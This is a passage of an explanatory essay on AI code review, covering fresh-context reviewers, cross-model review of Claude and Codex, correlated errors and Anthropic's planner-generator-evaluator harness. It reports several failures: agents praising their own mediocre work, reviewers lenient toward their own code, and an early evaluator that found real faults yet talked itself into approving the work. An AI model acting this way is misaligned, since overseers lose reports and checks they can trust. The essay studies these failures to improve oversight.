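If the author's reasoning mainly misleads reviewers, then adding it to a fresh session should make the review worse. Luo, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory*, tested this on code. Three coding agents each attempted 113 programming tasks, and a language model compared their 339 solutions with reference solutions and wrote 882 comments on what was wrong. GPT-5.6 Sol then reviewed each solution in a separate session. It could always inspect the patch and the repository, and the researchers varied what else it had:

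| What the reviewer had besides the code | Comments recovered | Typical cost per review |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.0% | $0.36–0.56 |
| The author's full log | 25.9% | Not given |
| The log, to consult only after a first look at the code | 27.1% | $0.71–1.06 |
| The messages between user and agent, without commands or output | 29.0% | $0.45–0.60 |
| The log, which the reviewer first turned into a list of questions to check | 30.4% | $1.13–2.06 |

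All the reviewers with access to the author's work did better on average than those without it. Those who had the messages found more problems despite writing slightly fewer comments, 1,890 against 1,945. But the study doesn't report precision, because a comment that matches nothing on the list may still be valid.

In one of the tasks, the author's explanation helped the reviewer find a mistake. The author, an agent, had to extend cattrs, a Python library that converts raw data into typed objects and lets developers register their own conversion functions. The agent wrote that it would add a separate path for partly valid data, and that this path would still call those functions. The reviewer tested this claim by registering a function that always returned 999 and running the new path. It got 1, which showed that the path had not called the function.

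The full log did slightly lower recall when GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed code written by GPT-5.6 Sol. Out of 185 comments, the reviewers recovered 28 instead of 30 in one harness and 30 instead of 31 in the other. This is consistent with a bias towards one's own work, but the differences are tiny, and the messages alone raised the counts to 31 and 40. Reviewers given the full log read only about a tenth of it, so the experiment provides little evidence about a model with the entire history in its context.

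A more serious difficulty is that the reviewers with only the code had no description of the task, while the log and the messages both begin with the user's request. The gain may therefore come from the request, from the agent's explanations or from both. Luo and colleagues did not test a reviewer given the request but no log, which is the condition most developers would want to know about.

Outside code, the effect of seeing the author's reasoning seems to depend on the judge. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) had models judge answers to factual questions with and without the reasoning behind them. In one test, 23% of the answers were correct. A small model, Qwen3-8B, wrongly accepted 38% of all the answers when it saw them alone and 66% when it also saw the reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate fell from 22% to 6%, apparently because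 it detected errors in the reasoning, but it also rejected about 44% of the correct answers, up from 9%. When a stronger model had written the reasoning, all the judges became more likely to accept wrong answers.

### What to hand to a fresh evaluator

Current practice favours reviewing in a fresh context. Anthropic recommends it, and OpenAI's Codex runs its built-in review in a new thread with no earlier conversation. Course slides from UT Austin advise starting the reviewer from the changes, "not the builder's story", but add that the new context is "not automatically smarter".

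The changes alone often don't give a reviewer enough information, though. Suppose a function skips malformed rows in a file without reporting them. If the user asked for an import that never stops on bad rows, the skipping is deliberate. If the file contains payments and the user asked for every row, it's a serious defect. The code is the same in both cases, so a reviewer who sees only the code must either guess or flag it every time. This missing context mattered little in Song's test, because a reader can recognise errors like the missing Saturday from the artifact itself.

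The reviewer should therefore receive the request and any acceptance criteria, preferably in the user's own words, since the generator's summary could pass on a misreading. The code reviewer in *Agents of Discovery* (2025), a multi-agent research system, for example, starts every review with a clean context but gets the task description and the general requirements to compare with the code.

Current models do this comparison well on small programs. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Farrag (2026) gave six models short Python and Java programs with a written requirement for each. When asked only for a verdict, the models rejected 3.7% of the correct programs and accepted 1.0% of the faulty ones. When also asked for an explanation and a fix, they rejected 5.9% of the correct programs. Farrag was repeating *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), which had found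 far more false rejections, but some of the programs it counted as correct turned out to be wrong. The results don't carry over to large changes, where the requirement rarely fits in a paragraph and the bug may be in how two files interact.

For such changes, the reviewer also needs access to the surrounding code. According to *Agentic Repository Mining* (2026), Anthropic gave its review agents wider access to repositories after finding that they needed it to detect a critical bug. Pasting everything into the prompt is less promising. In *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026), ChatGPT matched fewer of the human reviewers' comments when the prompt included many more files. Selective context worked better in *Improving LLM-Based Go Code Review through Issue-List Generation and Context Augmentation* (2026), where adding neighbouring code and similar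 past changes raised the main score by 3.76 percentage points.

The hardest decision is whether to give the reviewer the generator's explanations. The cattrs case suggests giving them to a strong reviewer as claims to test, ideally after it has read the code and formed its own view. With a weaker reviewer, leaving them out is probably safer. The reviewer could also ask about intent, as *Code Review is a Conversation* (2026) proposes. Adding answers to the reviewer's questions made no significant difference in Song's two-round experiment, but that is little evidence against asking about intent. The "author" who answered was a fresh session that had seen only the artifact and the questions, so it knew no more about the user's intentions than the reviewer did.

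Reviewers can't find some errors without the underlying evidence, as the first version of *Cross-Context Review* shows. Song describes in an appendix how two fresh sessions reviewed it before publication. One found 15 errors, including numbers in the abstract that disagreed with the tables. The other found invented or incorrect author names in 7 of the 15 references. Neither session caught the false statement that the ranking held in all three runs. The paper did not give the scores for each run, so a reviewer with only the manuscript could not have checked that statement.

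## Reviewing with a different model

A reviewer in a fresh session doesn't see the earlier conversation, but it is still the same model, with the same gaps in its training. Developers can instead give the code to another company's model. Song notes that OpenAI publishes a plug-in that calls Codex from inside Claude Code. To show that using a second model helps, an experiment has to compare its review with one from a fresh session of the first model. A comparison with no review wouldn't separate the benefit of a different model from the benefit of any additional review.

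### Six pairings of Claude and Codex

*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison with two agents, Claude (Opus 4.7 running in Claude Code) and Codex (running on GPT-5.5). The agents wrote Python solutions to 116 medium and hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent programming-contest problems with hidden tests. Some drafts went straight to the tests. Others went first to a reviewer, which saw the problem and the draft in a new call and could not run any code. The reviewer had to look for bugs and return either the original draft or a complete corrected program.

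| Writer | Passed without review | Passed after review by Claude | Passed after review by Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 91.4% (106 tasks) | 91.4% (106) | 82.8% (96) |
| Codex | 71.6% (83 tasks) | 89.7% (104) | 84.5% (98) |

Codex gained 12.9 points from reviewing its own drafts, so most of the improvement from Claude's review of them was available without a second model. Claude gained nothing from reviewing its own drafts, possibly because it had already checked more while writing. It took 86 seconds per draft, compared with 39 for Codex.

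Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, found a similar pattern outside programming. They had 37 open models solve and check problems in mathematics, logic and factual knowledge. The Qwen3 and DeepSeek models used phrases such as "let me check" in 96% and 73% of their solutions, and gained very little from checking their answers again. Older Llama and Qwen models used such phrases in only 1–2% of solutions and gained more. If the same is true of code, Codex might have closed part of the gap by thinking longer on its first attempt. Xiang and colleagues ran both agents at "high" reasoning effort and did not test GPT-5.5's higher setting.

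Replacing the same-model reviewer with the other model had opposite effects on the two writers. Codex's drafts did better by six tasks when Claude reviewed them. The paper reports no significance test for this difference, and a net gain of six would reach the usual 5% level only if no task went the other way. Claude's drafts did worse by ten tasks when Codex reviewed them, and this difference was significant after a correction for multiple comparisons.

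The final pass rate depended much more on the reviewer than on the writer. It was about 90% after Claude's reviews and about 84% after Codex's, regardless of which model had written the draft. This makes sense if the reviewer was partly solving the problem again, with the draft as a hint.

Each model wrote and reviewed equally often in the same-model and cross-model pairings, so the totals largely cancel out the difference in ability. The same-model pairs passed 204 of 232 tests and the cross-model pairs passed 200, so using a different model brought no benefit on average on these problems. Two models are too few to settle the matter, and Caridad (2026) reports in *Models are worse at reviewing their own code* that, on real pull requests, each of these two models found more serious bugs in the other's code.

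### Regression by review

A pass rate combines the drafts a reviewer repairs with the ones it breaks. When a correct draft fails after a reviewer has changed it, the result is a regression by review. The counts from Xiang and colleagues show how much this matters:

| Writer | Reviewer | Failing drafts fixed | Correct drafts broken | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Claude | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 | +21 |
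| Codex | Codex | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 | +15 |
| Claude | Claude | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 | 0 |
| Claude | Codex | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 | −10 |

Codex fixed as many of Claude's failing drafts as Claude did, but it did worse as a reviewer because it broke 13 correct drafts. In one case, Claude had correctly solved a problem about medians with a sorted list, and Codex replaced it with a heap-based solution that failed the hidden tests.

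Whether a reviewer helps also depends on how good the drafts are. If a share $p$ of drafts is correct, and the reviewer fixes a share $f$ of the failing drafts and breaks a share $r$ of the correct ones, then:

$$\text{change in pass rate} = f(1-p) - r\,p$$

For Codex reviewing Claude, $p$ is 0.914, $f$ is 0.30 and $r$ is about 0.123, which gives a loss of 8.6 points. With drafts as weak as Codex's own, where $p$ is 0.716, the same $f$ and $r$ would roughly break even. If a reviewer fixes 30% of failing drafts, the share of correct drafts it can break without a net loss falls as the writer improves, from about 12% for Codex's drafts to less than 3% for Claude's.

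The researchers read a selection of cases and suggest that Codex tended to start over when it was unsure, while Claude tended to keep the draft's structure and repair one part. They did not count rewrites, and there were exceptions for each model. Claude broke one of its own correct solutions by changing how it handled a boundary case, and Codex repaired one of its own solutions by restoring values it had deleted.

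The prompt may have encouraged unnecessary changes. The reviewer had to look for inefficiencies as well as bugs and always return a full program, so there was no separate step for deciding whether to change anything. Xiang and colleagues propose adding such a step. A longer prompt is not necessarily safer, since *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* reports that more elaborate prompts can make models more likely to criticise correct code.

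A team can also limit the damage by asking the reviewer for findings instead of a new program, or by running its tests on both versions before accepting the reviewer's version. The tests would have to cover the behaviour the reviewer broke. In a real project, a reviewer with permission to run code might notice some of these regressions, so the experiment probably understates what such a reviewer can do.

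### Fixes that only changed the formatting

At least one of Claude's 26 fixes corrected a formatting problem rather than a programming error. Codex had put code fences, the markers that chat programs use to display code, around its solution to problem 3562, so the evaluator could not read the program. The solution passed after Claude removed the fences.

Xiang and colleagues give this as an example but do not say how many other fixes were like it. They excluded tasks where they could not extract a program from the agent's answer, but this case evidently got through. A short script could have removed the fences, so any such fix exaggerates the value of the review and understates how well Codex writes code.

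Claude's reviews of Codex's drafts produced 26 fixes and 5 regressions. At least 12 of those fixes would have to be formatting repairs before the improvement lost significance at the 5% level, without correction for multiple comparisons. The harm from Codex's reviews is less certain. Codex also wrote the final program in those reviews, so it could have added fences to some of Claude's working solutions. The paper describes no such case, but if just 2 of the 13 regressions happened this way, the drop would no longer be significant.

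### What the second review costs

Claude alone cost $0.226 per task and passed 91.4% of the tests. Codex followed by a Claude review cost $0.443 and passed 89.7%. The accuracy is about equal, with a difference of only two tasks, but the pair cost nearly twice as much and took 112 seconds instead of 86. A developer who can use Claude for this kind of problem has little reason to start with Codex and then pay for a Claude review to correct it.

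If Codex has to write the code, a review is easier to justify:

| Review of Codex's draft | Extra cost per task | Extra time per task | Extra tasks passed | Cost per extra pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By Codex | $0.12 | 29 s | 15 | $0.95 |
| By Claude | $0.25 | 74 s | 21 | $1.40 |

Choosing Claude over Codex as the reviewer brought six more passes for about $15 extra over the whole set, or roughly $2.50 each, which the average of $1.40 doesn't show. This is very little compared with the cost of an hour of a developer's time, and many teams would pay it for code that matters. But they would also pay for the regressions, and the time a developer spends finding out why working code broke could easily cost more than the review.

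The dollar amounts reflect prices at the time of the experiment, and contest problems fit in a single file. A reviewer that has to read through a large repository would process more text, so these amounts are a poor guide to the cost of reviewing a pull request.

### One review from each model

In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song measured how many planted errors the reviewers found, without asking them to repair anything. The study reused the 30 artifacts, 150 errors and 360 same-model reviews from *Cross-Context Review*. Song added 540 reviews by three outside models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash), for a total of 900. Each outside model reviewed every artifact three times with the user's request and three times without it.

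No outside model had a significantly higher F1 than a fresh session of Claude Opus 4.6, the model that wrote the artifacts. GPT-5.4 came closest, with 32.3% against Opus's 28.6%. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 24.0% with the request and 27.0% without it.

Song then combined the findings of two reviews and counted how many different planted errors they had found. All the reviewers in this comparison saw only the artifact:

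| Reviews combined | Planted errors found | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Two by Claude | 64 of 150 | 42.7% |
| One by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 | 85 of 150 | 56.7% |
| Two by GPT-5.4 | 76 of 145 | 52.4% |
| One by Claude and one by GPT-5.4, on the same 145 errors | 82 of 145 | 56.6% |

(The last two rows leave out one artifact because a GPT-5.4 session failed on it.)

The mixed pair found 14 points more than two Claude reviews, a significant difference. But a single GPT-5.4 review found 64 errors, as many as the two Claude reviews together. GPT-5.4 was the better detector in this run, so adding it would have helped even if it tended to miss similar errors to Claude. The mixed pair found about 4 points more than two GPT-5.4 reviews, which was not a significant difference (95% confidence interval: −2 to 10 points).

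The experiment cannot separate the reviewer's ability from the effect of using a different model, because replacing a Claude review with a GPT-5.4 review changed both at once. All the artifacts came from Claude, so neither model reviewed work by GPT-5.4. With artifacts from both models, one could check whether each does better on the other's work, a comparison that the sums from the contest problems allow.

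The size of the gain also depends on which runs are paired. The three Claude runs found 56, 37 and 29 errors, and the main comparison used the one that found 56. Across all the runs, mixed pairs found between 44.7% and 56.7% of the errors, and pairs of Claude reviews found between 30.0% and 42.7%. The ranges don't overlap, but the pairs reuse the same reviews, so they aren't independent repetitions. The study also relies on the unverified same-model records and the lenient matching program described in the previous section.

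For code alone, the case for an outside reviewer is weaker. On the ten code artifacts, Claude's fresh session had the highest F1, 40.7%, compared with 37.2% for GPT-5.4 with the request and 29.8% without it. GPT-5.4 with the request found slightly more errors but raised more false alarms. On the ten tutorials, every outside reviewer beat every same-model one. Song does not break down the two-review comparison by artifact type, so the 14-point gain may come more from the tutorials than from the code.

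Different models can also have different gaps in their knowledge. About 9% of the outside reviewers' false alarms seemed to come from such gaps. Most of these were claims that a feature or tool did not exist. A developer who acts on one might remove something that works.

Song also looked for the same effect in published results from an older benchmark of errors in model responses, where the mixed pair found only 0.5 points more than two same-model reviews, a difference that was not significant. The models and tasks were very different, and Song treats the check as neither a confirmation nor a contradiction. In the main experiment, adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer raised the share of errors found from 56.7% to 58.0%.

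Stone (2026), in *A Single LLM Is an Incomplete Code Reviewer*, reports a similar gain from one software team's records. Reviews by one provider's models covered 33.6% of 154 confirmed issues on average, and those by two providers covered 57.1%. However, four of the five providers' models reviewed only part of the code, and the calculation counts an issue as missed even if the provider never saw the artifact containing it. Some of the gain therefore came from reviewing more of the work. The team also never ran a model twice on identical code, so it is unclear from the records whether a second review by the same model would have helped as much.

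### A stricter reviewer or a better one

In the review experiment from *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, each of ten models judged its own code and the other nine models' code, and they did little better than guessing. The ten included newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. For each model, the researchers paired 109 of its wrong implementations with correct ones it had written for the same requests. The reviewers worked in fresh sessions and could write and run tests.

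The three GPT models treated their own code very differently from everyone else's:

| Verdict by the three GPT reviewers | On their own code | On other models' code |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a wrong implementation | 68–82% | 37–52% |
| Rejected a correct implementation | 14–34% | 45–61% |

Reviewers were stricter with other models' code, but there is little sign that they were better at telling correct code from incorrect code. They rejected more of the other models' incorrect code, as the top row shows, but they also rejected more of the correct code, and each difference was roughly 30 points. A reviewer that rejected more code at random would produce the same pattern, so the top row alone is not enough reason to always use a different model.

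The result also shows that a fresh session does not always remove a model's leniency towards its own code. Khullar and colleagues found hardly any once a patch was in a new context, so the effect seems to vary between models or tasks.

Claude Opus 5.5's results are somewhat better evidence for using a different model as the reviewer. It accepted 91% of its own wrong implementations and 75% of other models', while rejecting only about 8% of correct code overall, so greater strictness can't explain all of the difference. But Opus 5.5 was also the strongest writer in the study, and its mistakes may be harder for any reviewer to spot. It rejected the wrong version and accepted the correct one in only 19% of the pairs, and that was the best result of the ten reviewers.

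### Errors that two models share

Two reviewers have correlated errors if a mistake that one misses is more likely than average to escape the other as well. In Song's comparison, the Claude review missed 94 of the 150 planted errors and the GPT-5.4 review missed 86. If the misses had been independent, both would have missed about 54:

$$150 \times \frac{94}{150} \times \frac{86}{150} \approx 54$$

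They actually missed 65 in common. Some errors are hard for any reader to find, which may explain part of the excess. Either way, the second reviewer catches fewer of the errors the first one missed than its own score would suggest.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models choose the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions. In a dataset of 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong answers. In another dataset, with 349 models and more answer options per question, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

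Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. This makes it harder for teams to find a reviewer that is both strong and independent. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark another's, the judge gave credit for wrong answers that matched its own, so it overrated most models weaker than itself. The percentages don't carry over directly to code, because a program can be wrong in many more ways than an answer to a multiple-choice question.

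Lu and colleagues found that models were more likely to accept a wrong answer from a model whose solutions resembled their own. On average, checking by a model from another family brought the largest gains, and self-checking the smallest. Part of that difference is expected, because a strong model's own answers contain fewer errors for a checker to remove. Still, the similarity of two models' solutions seems a more useful guide to choosing a reviewer than which company made them.

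A small calculation shows how much shared errors can matter. Suppose an agent makes 100 changes, 30 of them defective, and a reviewer catches 60% of defects. It catches 18, and 12 get through. Now suppose the reviewer shares the writer's misreading in half of the defective changes and catches none of those 15. It still catches 60% of the other 15, which is 9, so 21 get through:

$$30 \times \bigl(1 - 0.6 \times (1 - 0.5)\bigr) = 21$$

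A team that measured the 60% on bugs someone else planted would expect 12 defects to get through and have no warning of the other nine.

If a different model shares the misreading in only a fifth of the cases and is otherwise just as good, about 16 defects get through. But a model that shares no misreadings and catches only 30% of defects lets through 21, as many as the reviewer with the shared errors. Independence therefore helps only if the reviewer also catches enough defects. In Song's study, for example, Gemini 2.5 Flash's findings overlapped least with Claude's among the outside models compared for overlap, but when shown the request, it found only 20% of the planted errors, the lowest share of any reviewer.

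The calculation also assumes that the reviewer leaves the 70 correct changes alone. If it rewrites code and breaks about one in eight of them, as Codex did with Claude's drafts, it adds about 9 defects. Even if the reviewer shares no errors with the writer and repairs all 18 defects it catches, 21 changes would still be defective.

Some shared errors come from the request itself. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately and the system takes a majority vote, in the hope that the versions won't all fail on the same input. Knight and Leveson tested this with human programmers in 1986 and found that separately written versions often did fail together. According to *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), the causes included programmers interpreting ambiguous specifications the same way and taking similar approaches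 to the design.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) repeated the test with 48 programs written by coding agents. It found 429 coincident failures, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. The programs failed in similar ways even when different agents had written them in different programming languages. Majority voting still reduced the average number of failures considerably, so the extra versions were useful.

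The researchers repeatedly traced the failures to a few weak passages in the specification. A reviewer from another company would have worked from the same passages. For such defects, clarifying the specification is likely to help more than changing the reviewer, and the researchers propose using the shared failures to find the passages that need clarifying.

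## A builder and a separate tester: Anthropic's application harness

Prithvi Rajasekaran, an engineering lead at Anthropic Labs, built a harness whose evaluator opens the running application in a browser and tries to use it. Most of the reviewers described so far judged code by reading it. Anthropic published the account in March 2026 as *Harness design for long-running application development*. The harness built a game maker and a music program, each from a one-sentence request, over several hours without human help.

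Rajasekaran had noticed that agents confidently praise their own work even when a person can see that it is mediocre. The problem was worst in visual design, where no test can determine whether a page looks good, so in the first experiments one agent designed web pages and a second graded them. The idea came from generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network produces images or other data and a second learns to distinguish them from real examples. That method trains both networks, whereas Rajasekaran's agents only exchange text and the underlying model stays the same.

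### Planner, generator and evaluator

The version for whole applications has three agents. In the first build, all three ran on Claude Opus 4.5, so the evaluator and generator were separate agents using the same model.

The planner turns a request of one to four sentences into a product specification. Rajasekaran told it to be ambitious about features but to leave out detailed technical decisions, because a wrong one would carry over into everything built on it.

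The generator then works through the specification in blocks called sprints, one feature at a time. Before it writes any code for a sprint, it proposes what it will build and how to check that the result works. The evaluator reviews this proposal, and the two revise it until they agree on what "done" means. Rajasekaran calls this agreement a sprint contract. In *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)*, a talk about the same experiments, Anthropic engineers Prabaker and Wilson (2026) describe the evaluator objecting to excessive scope, weak tests and missing edge cases. The contract limits the generator's freedom to choose its own tests, and it sets the expected results in advance, as Myers's textbook recommends.

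The agents communicate through files. One writes a file, and another reads it and replies in the same file or a new one. This limits what the evaluator learns about the generator's thinking. According to Prabaker and Wilson, the team tried giving the evaluator the generator's full log but preferred a structured handoff, because reading the generator's reasoning can give the evaluator the same mistaken confidence.

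After each sprint, the generator assesses its own work and hands it to the evaluator. The evaluator uses Playwright, a tool for controlling a web browser, to click through the application as a user would. It also tests the server's responses and the state of the database. It then grades the sprint on product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. If any score falls below the threshold for its criterion, the sprint fails and the generator gets a detailed list of what went wrong.

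A threshold on each criterion is stricter than a threshold on the average. Suppose an application scores 9, 9 and 8 out of 10 on three criteria but 3 on functionality. Its average is 7.25, so it passes a rule that requires an average of 7 but fails one that requires at least 5 on every criterion. If the evaluator gives the broken functionality a 6 instead, the application passes both rules.

### One request, two game makers

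Rajasekaran gave a single agent and the full harness the same request to build a tool for making retro video games, with editors for levels and characters and a mode for playing the result. The single agent took 20 minutes and cost $9. The harness took 6 hours and cost $200, about 22 times as much.

The single agent's application looked plausible at first. Its editors opened, and in play mode the characters appeared along with a score and a health display. But nothing responded to the keyboard. The code that connected the characters to the running game was broken, and the interface gave no sign of where.

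The harness's planner expanded the request into 16 features, including animation, sound and an AI assistant for designing levels, spread over ten sprints. Rajasekaran could move a character and play the resulting game, but the character overlapped with a platform after landing on it, and one level had a wall too high to jump over.

The evaluator's findings were specific. The contract for the third sprint alone had 27 criteria for the level editor, and Anthropic published three examples of failures from the build:

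- A tool for filling a rectangle with tiles placed them only where the user started and stopped dragging.
- The Delete key didn't remove a selected starting point, because the code required two variables to be set and a click set only one of them.
- A request to reorder animation frames failed because the server read the word "reorder" in the address as a frame number.

The evaluator gave the line number and a corrected condition for the second fault, so it must have read the code as well as used the application. According to Prabaker and Wilson, the third fault had passed the unit tests, which check small pieces of code on their own.

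### A music program in three rounds

For the second build, Rajasekaran used the newer Claude Opus 4.6 and asked for a fully featured music production program that runs in a browser. The generator no longer worked in sprints. It built the entire application in one go, and the evaluator tested it afterwards and sent back its findings. This happened three times:

| Phase | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
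| Planning | 4.7 min | $0.46 |
| First build | 2 h 7 min | $71.08 |
| First evaluation | 8.8 min | $3.24 |
| Second build | 1 h 2 min | $36.89 |
| Second evaluation | 6.8 min | $3.09 |
| Third build | 10.9 min | $5.88 |
| Third evaluation | 9.6 min | $4.06 |
| Total | 3 h 50 min | $124.70 |

In the first evaluation, the evaluator called the program a "strong app" but found that several central features were display-only. Users couldn't drag audio clips along the timeline, the instruments had no control panels, and the effects had no visual editors. The specification explicitly required all of these features. In the second evaluation, the record button changed appearance but didn't capture sound from the microphone, and users still couldn't split a clip or resize it by dragging its edge. The effects had number sliders where the evaluator expected graphs.

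A generator could truthfully have reported that it had added a record button. The evaluator found the gap by checking what the button did.

The three evaluations together cost $10.39, about 8% of the total, and the resulting repairs cost another $42.77. Evaluation and repair added $53.16 to the $71.54 spent on planning and the first build, an increase of 74%. Rajasekaran did not publish the findings of the third evaluation, so it is unclear how many of the gaps remained at the end.

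The finished program had a working timeline, mixer and playback controls, and Rajasekaran made a short piece of music with it entirely by typing requests. Prabaker and Wilson said the music was poor. Claude can't hear, so the evaluator could check that a control changed the tempo but could not tell whether the song was good.

### Making the evaluator sceptical

Rajasekaran argues that tuning a separate evaluator to be sceptical is "far more tractable than making a generator critical of its own work." Prabaker offers the analogy that people can recognise the flaws in a painting or a meal without being able to make a better one. This explains why a model might judge better than it builds, but not why the judging should happen in a separate session, since the generator runs on the same model and should have the same ability.

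Self-attribution bias may be one reason, and the instructions may be another. A generator has to finish an application, so telling it to keep looking for reasons why the application isn't finished gives it conflicting goals. A developer can make a separate evaluator's prompt much harsher without making the generator hesitant. This seems plausible, but Rajasekaran bases the claim on an engineer's experience with both, reports no measurements, and doesn't describe a comparable effort to tune how the generator judges its own work.

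Separation alone was not enough. "Out of the box, Claude is a poor QA [quality assurance] agent," Rajasekaran writes. In early runs, the evaluator found real faults, then reasoned that they didn't matter much and approved the work anyway. It also tested superficially and missed subtler bugs. Prabaker and Wilson similarly describe early evaluators that put off the bugs they found instead of requiring a fix.

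By then the evaluator already had its own context, its own instructions and a browser. In the cases where it reasoned its way to approval, it had found the faults but reached the wrong verdict, so the generator never had to fix them. In an experiment like Song's, which counts the errors a reviewer lists, the evaluator would still have received full credit for those faults.

Rajasekaran tuned the evaluator by reading its logs, finding where its judgement differed from a person's, and changing its prompt to correct those differences. The grading seemed reasonable only after several rounds of these changes. For the web pages, Rajasekaran also gave the evaluator examples of designs with detailed scores, which kept its standards from drifting between rounds. According to Prabaker and Wilson, the aim was to correct weaknesses that recur across projects, so that a team needn't start again each time.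 They also say that an existing application needs an evaluator set up for its particular conventions.

Even the tuned evaluator missed small layout problems, awkward interactions and bugs in deeply nested features. Nobody has published its precision or recall, so we don't know how many real faults it missed or how many of its complaints were unfounded. Stricter instructions may also have caused more false alarms. A team that tunes an evaluator this way could hold back some applications that a person has judged and test the final prompt on them.

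Tuning the evaluator also took a lot of human judgement. Rajasekaran's preferences became part of its prompt, and the $200 for the game maker doesn't include the hours spent on that tuning. A developer who starts a second session and types "test this" will probably get something closer to the untuned evaluator.

### How much of the difference came from the evaluator

In the comparison between the two game makers, the harness produced a playable game and the single agent did not, but this doesn't show that the evaluator made the difference. Each condition had only one run, and another 20-minute run by the single agent might have produced a working game. Rajasekaran also judged both applications knowing which was which, although bias is unlikely to have much effect on judging whether a game responds to the keyboard.

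The conditions differed in many ways besides the evaluator. The harness had a planner, a specification with 16 features, written contracts and a visual design guide, and it cost about 22 times as much to run. A single agent with a $200 budget and instructions to keep improving its game might have noticed the dead controls. Rajasekaran doesn't say whether the single agent could operate its game in a browser. If it couldn't, giving it Playwright might have been enough for it to notice them.

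None of the three published findings concerns the connection between the characters and the game that broke in the single agent's version. Prabaker and Wilson say the decisive difference was that the evaluator launched the game and tried to play it. That is quite possible, but the generator may have got this connection right the first time because the contract described it. The evaluator's log would settle the question.

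The web-page experiment gives a more direct reason for caution. Both agents received the written grading criteria, and the generator's first pages, made before it had received any feedback, were already noticeably better than pages made without any special prompt. Some phrases in the criteria, such as a reference to "museum quality", steered the designs in a particular direction. The written criteria therefore helped before any separate evaluation, and a single agent could use the same text.

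Scores generally rose over 5 to 15 rounds and then levelled off, but Rajasekaran regularly preferred a page from the middle of a run to the last one. The same evaluator wrote the feedback and gave the scores, so scores may have risen partly because the generator learned what that evaluator scored highly. Some later rounds still changed the design substantially. In the tenth round for a Dutch art museum page, the generator replaced its design with a three-dimensional gallery that visitors walk through.

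Rajasekaran tried to find out which parts of the harness mattered. A drastic first cut produced worse results, and it was hard to tell why. Rajasekaran then removed one component at a time. Without the planner, the generator built an application with fewer features. The evidence for the evaluator is the list of gaps it found in the music program, which strongly suggests that it found real problems. But Rajasekaran published no single-agent build of the music program, so it is unknown whether those findings were worth their cost.

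Other researchers have designed experiments that could separate these effects. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) compares several harnesses on customer-service tasks for shops and airlines. One condition gives the agent a plan written in advance. Another gives it a sham plan of the same length, made of shuffled words from the company's policy, to test whether any extra text would have the same effect. A third has an evaluator and a repair procedure, and in a fourth the model writes its own plan. The most useful addition to the game-maker experiment would be a single agent with the planner's specification, a browser and a $200 budget, with each condition run several times.

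### Restarting the builder is a different remedy

Anthropic's earlier harnesses also used fresh sessions, but to solve a different problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work too early as it approached what it took to be its context limit, which Anthropic calls context anxiety. Summarizing older conversation didn't fix this, so the harnesses reset the context by ending the session and starting a new agent, which continued from a written handoff describing the current state and the next steps.

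After a reset, a new builder agent starts with a clean context and continues from the previous agent's account of what works. If the handoff lists the play mode as finished, the new agent has little reason to test it. An evaluator with its own context has the job of checking that claim, however long the builder's session has lasted.

The two game makers provide no test of resets. Opus 4.5 had largely lost the habit of stopping early, so Rajasekaran dropped the resets and let the generator work in one continuous session with automatic summaries. InfoQ's *Anthropic Designs Three-Agent Harness Supports Long-Running Full-Stack AI Development* (2026) nonetheless presents resets as part of the three-agent design, so readers could mistakenly credit them with the result. Accounts also differ on which model had the habit. Prabaker attributed it to Opus 4.5 and its disappearance to Opus 4.6, while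 Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* agrees with Rajasekaran that the resets were a response to Sonnet 4.5.

Even with its own context, the evaluator can share a misreading with the generator, because it helps write the contract and both agents work from the planner's specification. According to the talk, the harness regularly reinserts that specification into their sessions. Giving the evaluator the user's original sentence would help only a little, because a single sentence leaves most of the product unspecified.

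### When an evaluator is worth its cost

The evaluator became less useful when the model improved. With Opus 4.5, the builds were at the edge of what the generator could do alone, and the evaluator found significant problems throughout. With Opus 4.6, the generator handled many of the same tasks well without help, and Rajasekaran calls the evaluator unnecessary overhead for those. It still helped with the harder parts, such as the features missing from the music program. Rajasekaran concludes that an evaluator is worth paying for when a task is beyond what the current model can do reliably alone.

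A simple calculation makes the rule more precise. Let $p$ be the chance that the unchecked work has a serious defect, and $c$ the chance that the evaluator catches it. Let $L$ be the loss if the defect gets through, $R$ the cost of repairing it, and $E$ the cost of the evaluation. Ignoring false alarms, an evaluation pays for itself if:

$$p \cdot c \cdot (L - R) > E$$

The first evaluation of the music program cost $3.24, and the next round of building cost about $37. Suppose an evaluator catches half of all serious defects, and fixing each one takes another $37 round. If a missed defect would cost the developer $100, evaluation is worthwhile only when more than about 10% of builds have one. If it would cost $1,000, the threshold is about 0.7%. A better model produces fewer builds with serious defects, so evaluation stops being worthwhile for inexpensive defects long before it does for expensive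 ones.

But a developer doesn't know $p$, and the generator's own confidence is a poor guide to it. A team that removes its evaluator also loses the evidence that would show whether that was a mistake. Evaluating a random sample of finished work would be a reasonable compromise.

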